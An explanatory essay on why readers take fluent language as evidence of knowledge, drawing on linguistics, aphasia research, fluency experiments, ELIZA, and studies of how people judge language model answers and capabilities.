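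Evidence from inside Claude suggests that something similar may be possible in a machine. When Anthropic's researchers blocked the J-space, the shared representations Claude uses for more demanding tasks, it could still converse fluently and recall simple facts. This seems similar to Constantin's person who isn't concentrating, but the researchers had to block the representations to produce it, and the result doesn't show how often Claude answers ordinary questions without relying on them.

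## Why fluent speech is taken as a sign of knowledge

People who read a chatbot's answer usually can't see what produced it, so they judge the text by habits they formed listening to other people. These habits are hard to set aside because they are mostly good.

### How listeners use fluency

Suppose a householder asks a stranger why the boiler keeps cutting out, and the stranger explains for five minutes without hesitating or contradicting himself. Suppose also that one person in five understands boilers, and that 90 per cent of those who do could talk like this, but only 5 per cent of those who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the chance that the stranger understands boilers as (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 82 per cent.

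The figures are invented, but the inference works whenever people who don't know a subject find it hard to keep talking fluently about it. If people who knew nothing about boilers could talk this way as easily as plumbers, the chance would stay at 20 per cent however good the explanation sounded.

Until recently, every fluent speaker was a person with senses, a memory and goals. Even someone who only pretends to understand boilers has lived in heated rooms, remembers the question and wants something from the conversation. Listeners could therefore assume that any fluent speaker had all three.

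Listeners have to work out what a speaker means, because the words alone seldom settle it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1957 that to mean something by a remark is to intend it to have an effect on listeners, partly through their recognising that intention. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he described how listeners work out the intention by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Cooperating includes giving enough information, staying relevant, and not saying things that are false or that the speaker lacks evidence for.

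In Grice's example, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. The passer-by said neither, but the driver assumes the passer-by believes both, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. A reader who interprets a chatbot's sentence the same way will assume there are beliefs and evidence behind it that may not exist, and the chatbot will seem to know more than it has stated.

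### Two fallacies about language and thought

Mahowald and colleagues call one common mistake the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. People who make it see long stretches of coherent text and conclude that whatever wrote them must have rich knowledge and be able to reason. The other mistake, "bad at thought -> bad at language", is more common among critics, who notice that a model lacks common sense or contradicts itself about the world and conclude that it must be a poor model of language.

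"If it speaks well, it thinks well" and "if it thinks badly, it speaks badly" are contrapositives, so they are logically the same claim. A single system that speaks well and thinks badly would refute both. Enthusiasts and critics can therefore disagree about chatbots while sharing the assumption that speaking well requires thinking well.

People also infer poor thinking from poor speech. Michalowski notes in *Separating logic and language* that people often mistake the communication difficulties of someone with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, for difficulties in thinking. In the same article, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko says that stuttering or speaking a second language isn't a sign of low ability either. Someone could accept all this and still believe that fluent speech requires thought.

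Mahowald and colleagues separate speech from thought by distinguishing two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is", and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is acceptable English although "a days" isn't. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that aren't specific to language. They list four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and understanding other people.

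In one example, language models had learned the correct form of sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". But when a prompt added that the syntax was now better, the models had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

Formal competence also seems to require surprisingly little training text. In a 2023 competition, a model trained on roughly as much language as a child hears chose the grammatical sentence in 86 per cent of test pairs, compared with 89 per cent for people. Mahowald and colleagues concluded in early 2024 that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English but that their functional competence was patchy. Models have since become much better at reasoning.

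Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, doubted that the models have even formal competence. They showed that ChatGPT detected agreement errors inconsistently and sometimes defended its verdicts with explanations that no human speaker would give. This evidence is limited, because the examples are from early 2023 and explaining a grammatical rule is a different skill from following it. Their point about meaning is stronger, because meaning involves both formal and functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words as formal and general knowledge of concepts as functional, but it is hard to say where knowing the word "boiler" stops and knowing about boilers begins.

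### Language and reasoning in the brain

The distinction comes from research on the human brain. When people understand or produce sentences, a set of connected areas called the language network, usually on the left side, becomes more active. Researchers locate this network in each person by comparing scans taken while the person reads sentences with scans taken while they read lists of made-up words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that the network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes.

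The most recent test was on logic. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults as they worked on three kinds of puzzle. In one, people saw lists of numbers change, such as 8, 6 becoming 6, 8, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The third used geometric patterns.

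People had to read the puzzles with premises, so the language areas responded strongly to them. But the response was no greater for hard deductions than for easy ones, which suggests that these areas processed the sentences while other parts of the brain handled the logic. Finding a rule for numbers raised activity in the language areas slightly, by about a sixth as much as reading sentences did. The pattern puzzles had no reliable effect on it.

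A brain scan can show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. To find that out, researchers study people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand language. Some of them can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and play chess. The McGovern Institute's *Ask the brain can we think without language* (2019) adds that they can tell whether a drawing shows something that could really happen, and that they laugh when it shows something impossible. The composer Vissarion Shebalin kept writing music after a stroke left him with aphasia.

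Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both had trouble telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as people without brain damage. G.S. explained some of the rules by drawing them. On a standard test of pattern reasoning, both scored well above the average for their ages, S.A. by 2.3 standard deviations and G.S. by 1.8.

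### The dispute over this evidence

Other researchers have found that people with aphasia reason badly. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 81 people after a stroke on the left side of the brain. Each had taken a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and the player has to work out the new one by being told "correct" or "incorrect". The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the 6 stages, compared with 4.4 for the other 35. People who had more trouble understanding speech tended to score lower.

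Kean and colleagues reply that areas for language and for reasoning lie close together, so a stroke can damage both. In Baldo and colleagues' sample, the damaged area was more than three times as large in people with aphasia as in those without it. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damaged area, but that doesn't account for which neighbouring areas were damaged.

They also tried to show that the problem was specific to reasoning. In a second group of 60 people, those with aphasia did significantly worse at putting pictures in order to tell a story, but not at spotting what was missing from a picture, once the analysis took account of age, education and the size of the injury. The contrast is less clear by the test's own norms, which classed 13.5 per cent of the people with aphasia as impaired at the story task and 18.9 per cent as impaired at the supposedly easier missing-item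 task.

Baldo and colleagues' other evidence comes from a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She did well at jigsaws and block patterns, but solved only 20 per cent of the pattern puzzles that required reasoning about relations. She had also had no schooling, although her parents, who had left school early, scored normally. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that growing up without language does harm, because people learn so much through it. But they point to other deaf people who grew up without language and still learned mathematics and could reason about causes.

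These results conflict less than the argument suggests. Baldo and colleagues claim that language supports reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves through problems. They don't claim that reasoning is impossible without language. Even two people who reason normally with almost no grammar are a serious problem for that stronger claim, and the average score of a large group can't cancel out their results.

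The claim that the language network stays inactive needs more qualification. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language areas take part when people judge pictures of events, although people can do the task without them. Researchers also disagree about whether such areas have fixed functions. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, notes that researchers have not agreed whether Broca's area, the best-known of the supposed language regions, is specific to language. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute much of this confusion to defining the area by its location, which groups together neighbouring patches with different functions. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, argue that language depends on changing interactions across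 much of the brain, so no single area can account for it.

Leivada and colleagues object to the inference because two abilities may rely on separate brain systems in adults and still have needed each other to develop. That seems right, and Kean and colleagues limit their conclusion to adults for this reason. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further and argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them. But he relies on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, which don't explain how G.S. found 39 rules.

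Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, ask whether language models separate formal and functional linguistic competence internally. They take no position on the brain, and their question can't be answered with brain scans because it is about models.

Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right about all of this, aphasia is an example of thought without language, while the worry about chatbots is that they might have language without much thought. The brain evidence makes that possibility more believable, because if one system can work without the other, the reverse may also be true. To find out whether it is, we need to study people who speak fluently but reason poorly.

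### Fluent people with impaired thinking

Fedorenko and colleagues give the examples of Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, two genetic conditions that cause intellectual disability but, they say, leave language close to typical. They add that schizophrenia can affect reasoning while sparing language. The genetic examples are weaker than this suggests. Many people with Down syndrome have particular trouble with grammar. Early reports on Williams syndrome described remarkable language alongside severe disability. However, a 2007 review by the psychologist Jon Brock found that grammar was generally no better than overall mental ability would predict.

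Fluent aphasia looks like a closer match. People with Wernicke's aphasia, the best-known form, speak with normal speed and rhythm but use wrong or invented words and understand little of what others say. In an example from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, a speaker who wants to take the dog out begins "that smoodle pinkered". A 2004 Danish study classified 16 per cent of 270 people with aphasia after a first stroke as having Wernicke's aphasia, and 5 of the 46 people in Baldo and colleagues' card-sorting sample had it. A listener notices the problem within a sentence or two, from the invented words and from answers that don't fit the questions.

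Those five people and two with a similar condition had the lowest card-sorting scores, so they do combine fluent speech with poor problem-solving. But their language is badly damaged too. Although their speech has kept its normal sound and pace, they have lost much of the connection between words and meanings, which Mahowald and colleagues count as part of formal competence.

People who confabulate have much less trouble with language. Some people with severe memory disorders describe events that never happened, without intending to deceive or realizing that anything is wrong. A man who has been in hospital for a month might say that he spent yesterday at the office and describe a meeting there. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. A survey in The Hague in the 1980s found the syndrome in about 5 of every 10,000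 residents, though not everyone who had it would have confabulated.

The man's grammar and choice of words don't reveal that his story is false. A nurse who knows that he hasn't left the ward will see it at once, but a visitor might believe him. His relatives may also notice that the story changes from day to day. His story is the closest human parallel to a chatbot's invented reference, which also has the right form and plausible details. The man still knows what offices and meetings are, though, so he is wrong about what happened to him, not about the world in general.

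The third case is a way of talking found in some children with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. From the 1960s, doctors called it "cocktail party" speech. The children were chatty, articulate and fond of adult phrases, but what they said often had little content or relevance. Researchers in the 1970s reported it in a minority of children with hydrocephalus, mostly those with lower intelligence who also had spina bifida, a condition in which the spine doesn't form properly. Later studies by Marcia Barnes and Maureen Dennis found a milder version in children of average intelligence, who had good vocabularies but left out important parts when retelling a story.

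A visitor who chatted with one of these children for a minute might have been impressed. But as the conversation went on, the child repeated stock phrases, drifted off the subject or couldn't answer a question about what had just been said.

All of these people have a model of the world, and all of them see, act and remember to some degree. Most listeners have little or no experience with such speakers, so they have had no reason to stop trusting fluent speech. When they do meet one, the speech itself usually contains clues, such as invented words or wandering off the subject. Current chatbots rarely do either, so a reader has to check the facts, as a listener would with someone who confabulates.

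### Experiments on ordinary listeners

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported an experiment with sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile". They printed some in colours that stood out from a white background and others in colours that were harder to read. People judged the hard-to-read sentences true about half the time, as if guessing, and the clearer ones true slightly more often.

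Later work supports a narrower version of this finding. In 2008, Jochim Hansen and colleagues found that a clear sentence seemed truer mainly when it followed sentences that were hard to read, so the change mattered more than the clarity. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to take in, has a more dependable effect. A 2010 review of 51 studies found that repeating a statement raised ratings of its truth by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A related effect, in which hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully, disappeared when researchers pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it.

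The colour of a sentence is also very different from the fluency of a speaker. Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested something closer to spoken fluency in 2013, using a one-minute video about the genetics of calico cats. Some students watched an instructor who spoke smoothly and made eye contact, while others watched the same person give the same explanation haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember about twice as much as the others did, but they remembered hardly any more. The explanation was correct in both versions, so the experiment measured how students misjudged their own learning, not whether they misjudged the speaker's knowledge.

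The best-known experiment with an empty lecture dates from 1973. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in the training of doctors, and coached him to fill the talk with jokes, invented words, contradictions and irrelevant references. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard him in person, and another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators saw a recording. Most of the 55 gave favourable answers on a questionnaire, and none reported that the lecture was a fake.

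The study had no comparison group, and its questionnaire asked, for example, whether the lecturer had stimulated the audience's thinking, which an entertaining speaker might well do without knowing the subject. Ware and Reed Williams improved the design in 1975 by varying both how much the lecture contained and how lively it was. A 1982 review of such experiments found that a lively delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, while the amount of content had the reverse effect.

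In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to new groups of students and got the same favourable ratings each time. But when they asked the students directly whether they had learned anything, the students mostly said no. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that listeners praise fluent nonsense, but not that they take it for knowledge.

In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested whether meaningless sentences could seem profound without a speaker's performance. They collected sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which websites had generated by randomly putting fashionable words into grammatical patterns. In the first of four studies, about 280 students rated ten such sentences for profundity from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", and about a quarter of the students gave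 an average of 3 or more. In a later study, people rated plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" much lower, so they weren't just rating everything highly. Researchers have since found similar results in other countries, including Sweden and Slovakia.

The sentences are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since the program that made them had no concern for truth, but their readers weren't necessarily foolish. Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence nobody meant, and on Grice's account, people will try to. When a researcher asks a student to rate a sentence, the student has good reason to assume that somebody wrote it for a purpose. The students were also rating depth, and might not have agreed that the sentences were true or that their author knew anything.

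The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum deliberately used people's habit of taking fluent speech as a sign of knowledge in ELIZA, a program he described in 1966. ELIZA looks for a keyword in what a user types and applies a rule to the words around it. If someone types "It seems that you hate me", a rule takes the word between "you" and "me" and returns "What makes you think I hate you?" When no keyword matches, the program gives a stock remark such as "Please go on". It stores a few of the user's phrases but no information about what they mean.

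Weizenbaum gave the best-known version of ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without arousing suspicion. He observed that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that the therapist knows about boats and has some reason for asking.

Weizenbaum wrote that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. These are anecdotes, and people can want privacy while typing personal things without believing that anyone is listening. In a more careful test in 2024, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations and then say whether the other party was human. Participants took ELIZA for a person 22 per cent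 of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people. Unlike users in 1966, some of those fooled in the researchers' earlier tests could compare ELIZA with modern chatbots, and they thought it was too unhelpful to be one.

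## How well people judge what a language model knows

Anyone who reads a chatbot's answer has to decide how far to trust it. Researchers can compare this judgement with whether the answer was right, and with the probability the model assigned to the answer, which users usually don't see.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons with 301 adults in the United States. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. For the exam questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose.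 For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

Suppose we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. A person who is guessing will be more confident in the right one about half the time. The models were more confident in the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of such pairs, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in it in only 59 to 60 per cent. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

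People also greatly overestimated how often the answers to the exam questions were right. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 55 per cent of them right. The readers didn't know this, and they might have been less overconfident with everyday questions. But the unusually high number of wrong answers doesn't explain why people found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

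In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The shortest was a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", while the long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them spot wrong answers. Given a right and a wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one in 54 per cent of pairs with long explanations and 57 per cent of pairs with the single sentence.

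People did pay attention to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. This brought people's judgements closer to the models' confidence on both measures. It didn't help people answer the exam questions, because most of them didn't know the subjects. They agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right less often than the model.

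Wording that admits uncertainty can also mislead if the model has to invent reasons for being unsure. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it said the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound more certain than the models' probabilities justify. People who rate answers during post-training may prefer long, detailed ones. Once a model has written an answer, it may also continue with the text that best fits that answer, which is usually a justification. They didn't test either idea, and all three models are old by current standards.

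### Inferring one ability from another

Someone who has watched a colleague solve a hard problem expects them to solve an easier one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether people make similar inferences about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 sets of test problems.

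Most pairs of questions chosen at random did not change people's opinions, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that did. They then trained a statistical model to predict when somebody would change their mind. It predicted a change 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly answered an economics question about someone with an income of $10,000 who spends $8,000 and saves $10 of every extra $100. One of the options wrongly gave the share of extra income spent as 0.80, which is the share of total income spent. The true share is 0.90. People who saw the model get this right became more confident that it could work out

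((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)).

The answer is −3, and finding it takes only school arithmetic, but the model got it wrong. The inference would have been reasonable about a person, since people normally learn to multiply negative numbers before they study economics, but a language model doesn't have to learn things in that order.

To see what such a mistake could cost, suppose a shopkeeper has 100 sums like this one. Each sum the model gets right saves him £1 of work, but each one it gets wrong costs him £9, so using the model pays only if it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. At first he thinks it would get 80 per cent right, so he does the sums himself. After seeing the economics answer, he raises his estimate to 95 per cent and gives the model the sums. If it really gets 60 per cent right, he saves £60 on the right answers and loses £360 on the wrong ones. He would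 have lost nothing with a weaker model that had failed the economics question, because he wouldn't have used it.

Vafa and colleagues measure this effect by scoring each prediction as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where b is the person's estimate of the probability that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. The weight α is the harm from a mistake divided by the benefit of a right answer, which is 9 for the shopkeeper. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 90 per cent for him.

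Of the eight models scored, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.57) with a threshold of 50 per cent. With a threshold of 99 per cent, it had the lowest (0.379), and the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the highest (0.392). At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The results imply that people would have given every model a little over a 60 per cent chance of getting those questions right.

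The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking could easily be noise. The beliefs in this part of the study are also predictions from the statistical model, not answers from people who had used GPT-4. The study shows that people were hardly any better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models, but it doesn't establish that they put GPT-4 to worse use.

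A more capable model can give its users more wrong answers if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users assume the second model can do all three and give it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong. Users who give the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

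### What people think a chatbot is doing

People's expectations may depend on how they think a chatbot produces its answers. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults in August 2025. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the poll's published data. Asked what a chatbot does when it receives a question, 45 per cent of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28 per cent chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next. Another 21 per cent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a person wrote each answer.

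People knew somewhat more about training. About 39 per cent said that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while a third thought programmers had written down the rules. Half knew that chatbots can make things up.

The question about answering is unclear because many chatbots search the web before they reply, and guessing words is an incomplete description of how the others work. But unlike a search engine, which finds existing documents, a model can generate a reference to a document that nobody has written. Mishra suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, which is plausible, but the poll doesn't test it.

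The result complicates the claim that people treat chatbots as fluent humans. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a database is using an intuition about machines, which may be wrong for a different reason. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 5,119 adults named the first technology that AI brought to mind; 29 per cent mentioned chatbots and 3 per cent search engines. The survey measured associations, so it doesn't show how the respondents thought a chatbot worked.

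Many people attribute mental states to chatbots. In 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience. Two-thirds chose a rating above the bottom of the scale, though this group includes people who merely weren't certain that ChatGPT has no experiences. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings.

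In a 2025 experiment, Colombatto, Fleming and Jonathan Birch had 410 people rate a language model's mental capacities and then decide whether to take its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it more capable of experiences such as emotions took it slightly less often. Studies of whether people think chatbots are conscious therefore can't be used to measure how much people think chatbots know.

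The Turing test instead measures whether people can tell a machine from a person. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to act like a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions. They chose the 1966 program ELIZA 23 per cent of the time.

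GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so the large difference came from the way it talked. Many judges made small talk or asked about feelings instead of testing what the other party knew. The experiment shows that people can't reliably recognise a language model by its conversation when it has been told to sound human. It doesn't show how accurately they would judge its answers about tax or medicine.

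### Underestimating a model

People can also underestimate a language model after seeing it fail. In 2024, people often shared examples of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". This failure is weak evidence about a model's algebra, because the model receives the word as one or more tokens, not as separate letters. A reader who doesn't know this might reasonably conclude that the model can't do mathematics. Such mistakes may be common, because people in Vafa and colleagues' study changed their minds more readily after wrong answers.

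People can also underestimate a model if they assume that a correct description of its training covers everything the finished system can do. Lin counts the phrase "just autocomplete" as a misconception for this reason.

Lin finds traces of the same thinking in publishers' policies. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative and critical thinking as something a system has either completely or not at all. An editor would learn more by asking how reliably a particular system performs a particular task, and how somebody checked the result. That is good advice, but we can't tell from his examples how many people underestimate language models, or by how much.

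In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score that AI would reach on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best score at the time was about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and more than 50 per cent by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress by 2025. A language model called Minerva reached 50.3 per cent by June 2022.

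In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with excellent forecasting records how likely an AI system was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average answer was 8.6 per cent among AI specialists and 2.3 per cent among the forecasters. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. An event with a probability of 8.6 per cent sometimes happens, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests.

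In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because he thought this was too obvious for anyone to have written down. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer such questions. His remark was public by then and might have been in the training data, but the models could also answer many variations on it. He seems to have underestimated how much a network can infer beyond what its training text states directly.

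These forecasters knew how the models worked and weren't ordinary users misled by fluent prose. Most had probably reasoned from past progress or from the limits of the training data. Their mistakes show that knowing about next-token prediction isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do.

### Seeing people as language models

People who learn that a predictor can produce fluent text might start to think of humans as predictors too. Capraro (2026) calls this *LLMorphism*, "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". He argues that it reverses the older mistake of inferring a human mind from fluent language, because people may now infer from a machine's fluent language that human minds work like the machine.

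Capraro proposes two ways the belief could spread. One is by analogy, when people notice that human and model text are similar and assume that what produces them is similar too. The other is through vocabulary, since people have long described the mind in terms of the latest technology, such as hydraulics and then computers, and can now call a false memory a "hallucination" or an upbringing "training data".

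He also describes possible consequences. A teacher might accept a fluent essay as proof that a student understands the subject. A doctor might listen to a patient's articulate account and overlook how ill the patient looks. An employer who values staff for the documents they produce might think they could be replaced without losing anything.

LLMorphism is so far a hypothesis, and Capraro states that there is no direct evidence of how common it is or what effects it has. He also expects some people to resist it, including nurses and therapists, whose work constantly reminds them of what language leaves out. A first test could measure how much people agree with statements such as "When I talk, I am mostly predicting the next word", and whether reading about language models makes them agree more.

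Capraro's reasoning is sound, because similar sentences can come from very different processes, as fluent speakers with aphasia or memory disorders show. But he defines the belief as biased, so researchers would need to separate it from reasonable comparisons between people and language models. He accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Someone who thinks that people babble when they aren't concentrating, as Robin Hanson and Sarah Constantin do, isn't making the mistake he describes.

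### When capable models are hard to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found signs that the most capable models write less clearly than other models. We might expect the opposite if listeners take easy, fluent speech as a sign of knowledge. The researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and several versions of Claude, and counted features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading.

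Such features include:

- long stacks of nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator";
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it";
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe people or animals, as in a conversation "eating its own tail";
- pairs of words that seldom occur together.

All nine of the newest or most capable models used the last two features more than people did in comparable writing. Most also used more stacked nouns in conversation. The differences were generally smaller in the essays.

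Clark and colleagues also used a program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but favours common wording. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could often have written the same thing more plainly. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the writing of the older Llama models and the Olmo base model much less. Within the Olmo family, the effect was smallest in the base model, larger in the chat version and largest in the version trained to reason.

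Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, which rewards correct results whether or not the text is easy to follow. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to turn records of events into sentences and penalised it for length. It learned to leave out optional words such as "that", and the most strongly affected versions did so almost every time. It also left out "that" in phrases it hadn't been trained on. However, the effect spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and results from a model with 1.5 billion weights indicate only roughly what happens in the largest models.

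The study didn't test how quickly people read the text or how much of it they understood. The trend may not last, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features. But the least capable models in the study wrote most like people by some of these measures, so a reader who judged the models by how natural their sentences sounded could easily have preferred a less capable one.

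### Whether people can learn to judge better

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct people's beliefs about them automatically. In the Searchlight poll, frequent users were more likely to know that AI systems learn from text, but only 27 per cent of regular users chose the answer about guessing words, about the same as everyone else. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know that chatbots make things up (49 per cent against 52), a difference small enough to be chance.

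People who think they know a subject are not much better at judging a model's answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they would do on similar questions without the model. They found no evidence that those who expected to get more than half right were better than the others at judging GPT-3.5's answers. This measured people's opinion of their own knowledge, so real experts might still do better.

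Experience helps people recognise a chatbot's style. In a 2025 study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, five people who often used language models for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or a machine. Their majority verdict was wrong for only one article. One likely reason is that style is visible in every sentence, so frequent users get constant practice at recognising it. But they learn that an answer was false only if they check it or if something goes wrong when they rely on it.

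Learning about the technology may not be enough to improve people's judgment. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked 246 people to solve logic problems with ChatGPT and then estimate their scores. Most people overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show what effect good teaching about language models would have.

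There is better evidence for changing what the chatbot writes. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from what seemed to be an AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Unlike the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, this experiment showed people the different wording. The result suggests that people's ordinary habits of judging a speaker can still work on a chatbot if it expresses doubt at the right times.

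The experiments support a narrower version of the claim that people have no intuition for a speaker like a language model. People without special knowledge can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations, and they misjudge which of its abilities go together. But neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues gave their participants the same task with human speakers. People also find longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive even when the extra length adds nothing, so part of the problem may be that they are poor judges of any stranger's explanation.

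The stronger claim, that people can reliably judge what other humans know but not what language models know, is therefore still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could ask readers to tell right explanations from wrong ones, using explanations from both people and models on the same questions and with the same share of errors. If they told readers after each judgment whether it was correct, they could also measure how quickly people learn to judge models.

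## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

Researchers who agree about what a language model gets right and wrong can still disagree about how it differs from a person who knows the subject. Some think the model has less of what the person has, while others think it lacks something that more of the same training would never supply. They often misunderstand each other because "degree" and "kind" have more than one meaning.

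### What the words mean

Two things differ in degree if they are at different points on one scale, as a blurred photograph and a sharp one are. They can differ in kind because one lacks a property the other has. A black-and-white photograph has no colour, and making it sharper won't add any. They can also differ in kind because a threshold separates them. Water and ice are on the same temperature scale, but at the freezing point the water molecules lock into a crystal.

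Whether a property is out of reach depends on what can be changed. Making a black-and-white photograph sharper won't add colour, but using colour film will. Similarly, even if more text would never give a language model a certain ability, it doesn't follow that language models can't have it, because developers can also change the training task or connect the model to a camera.

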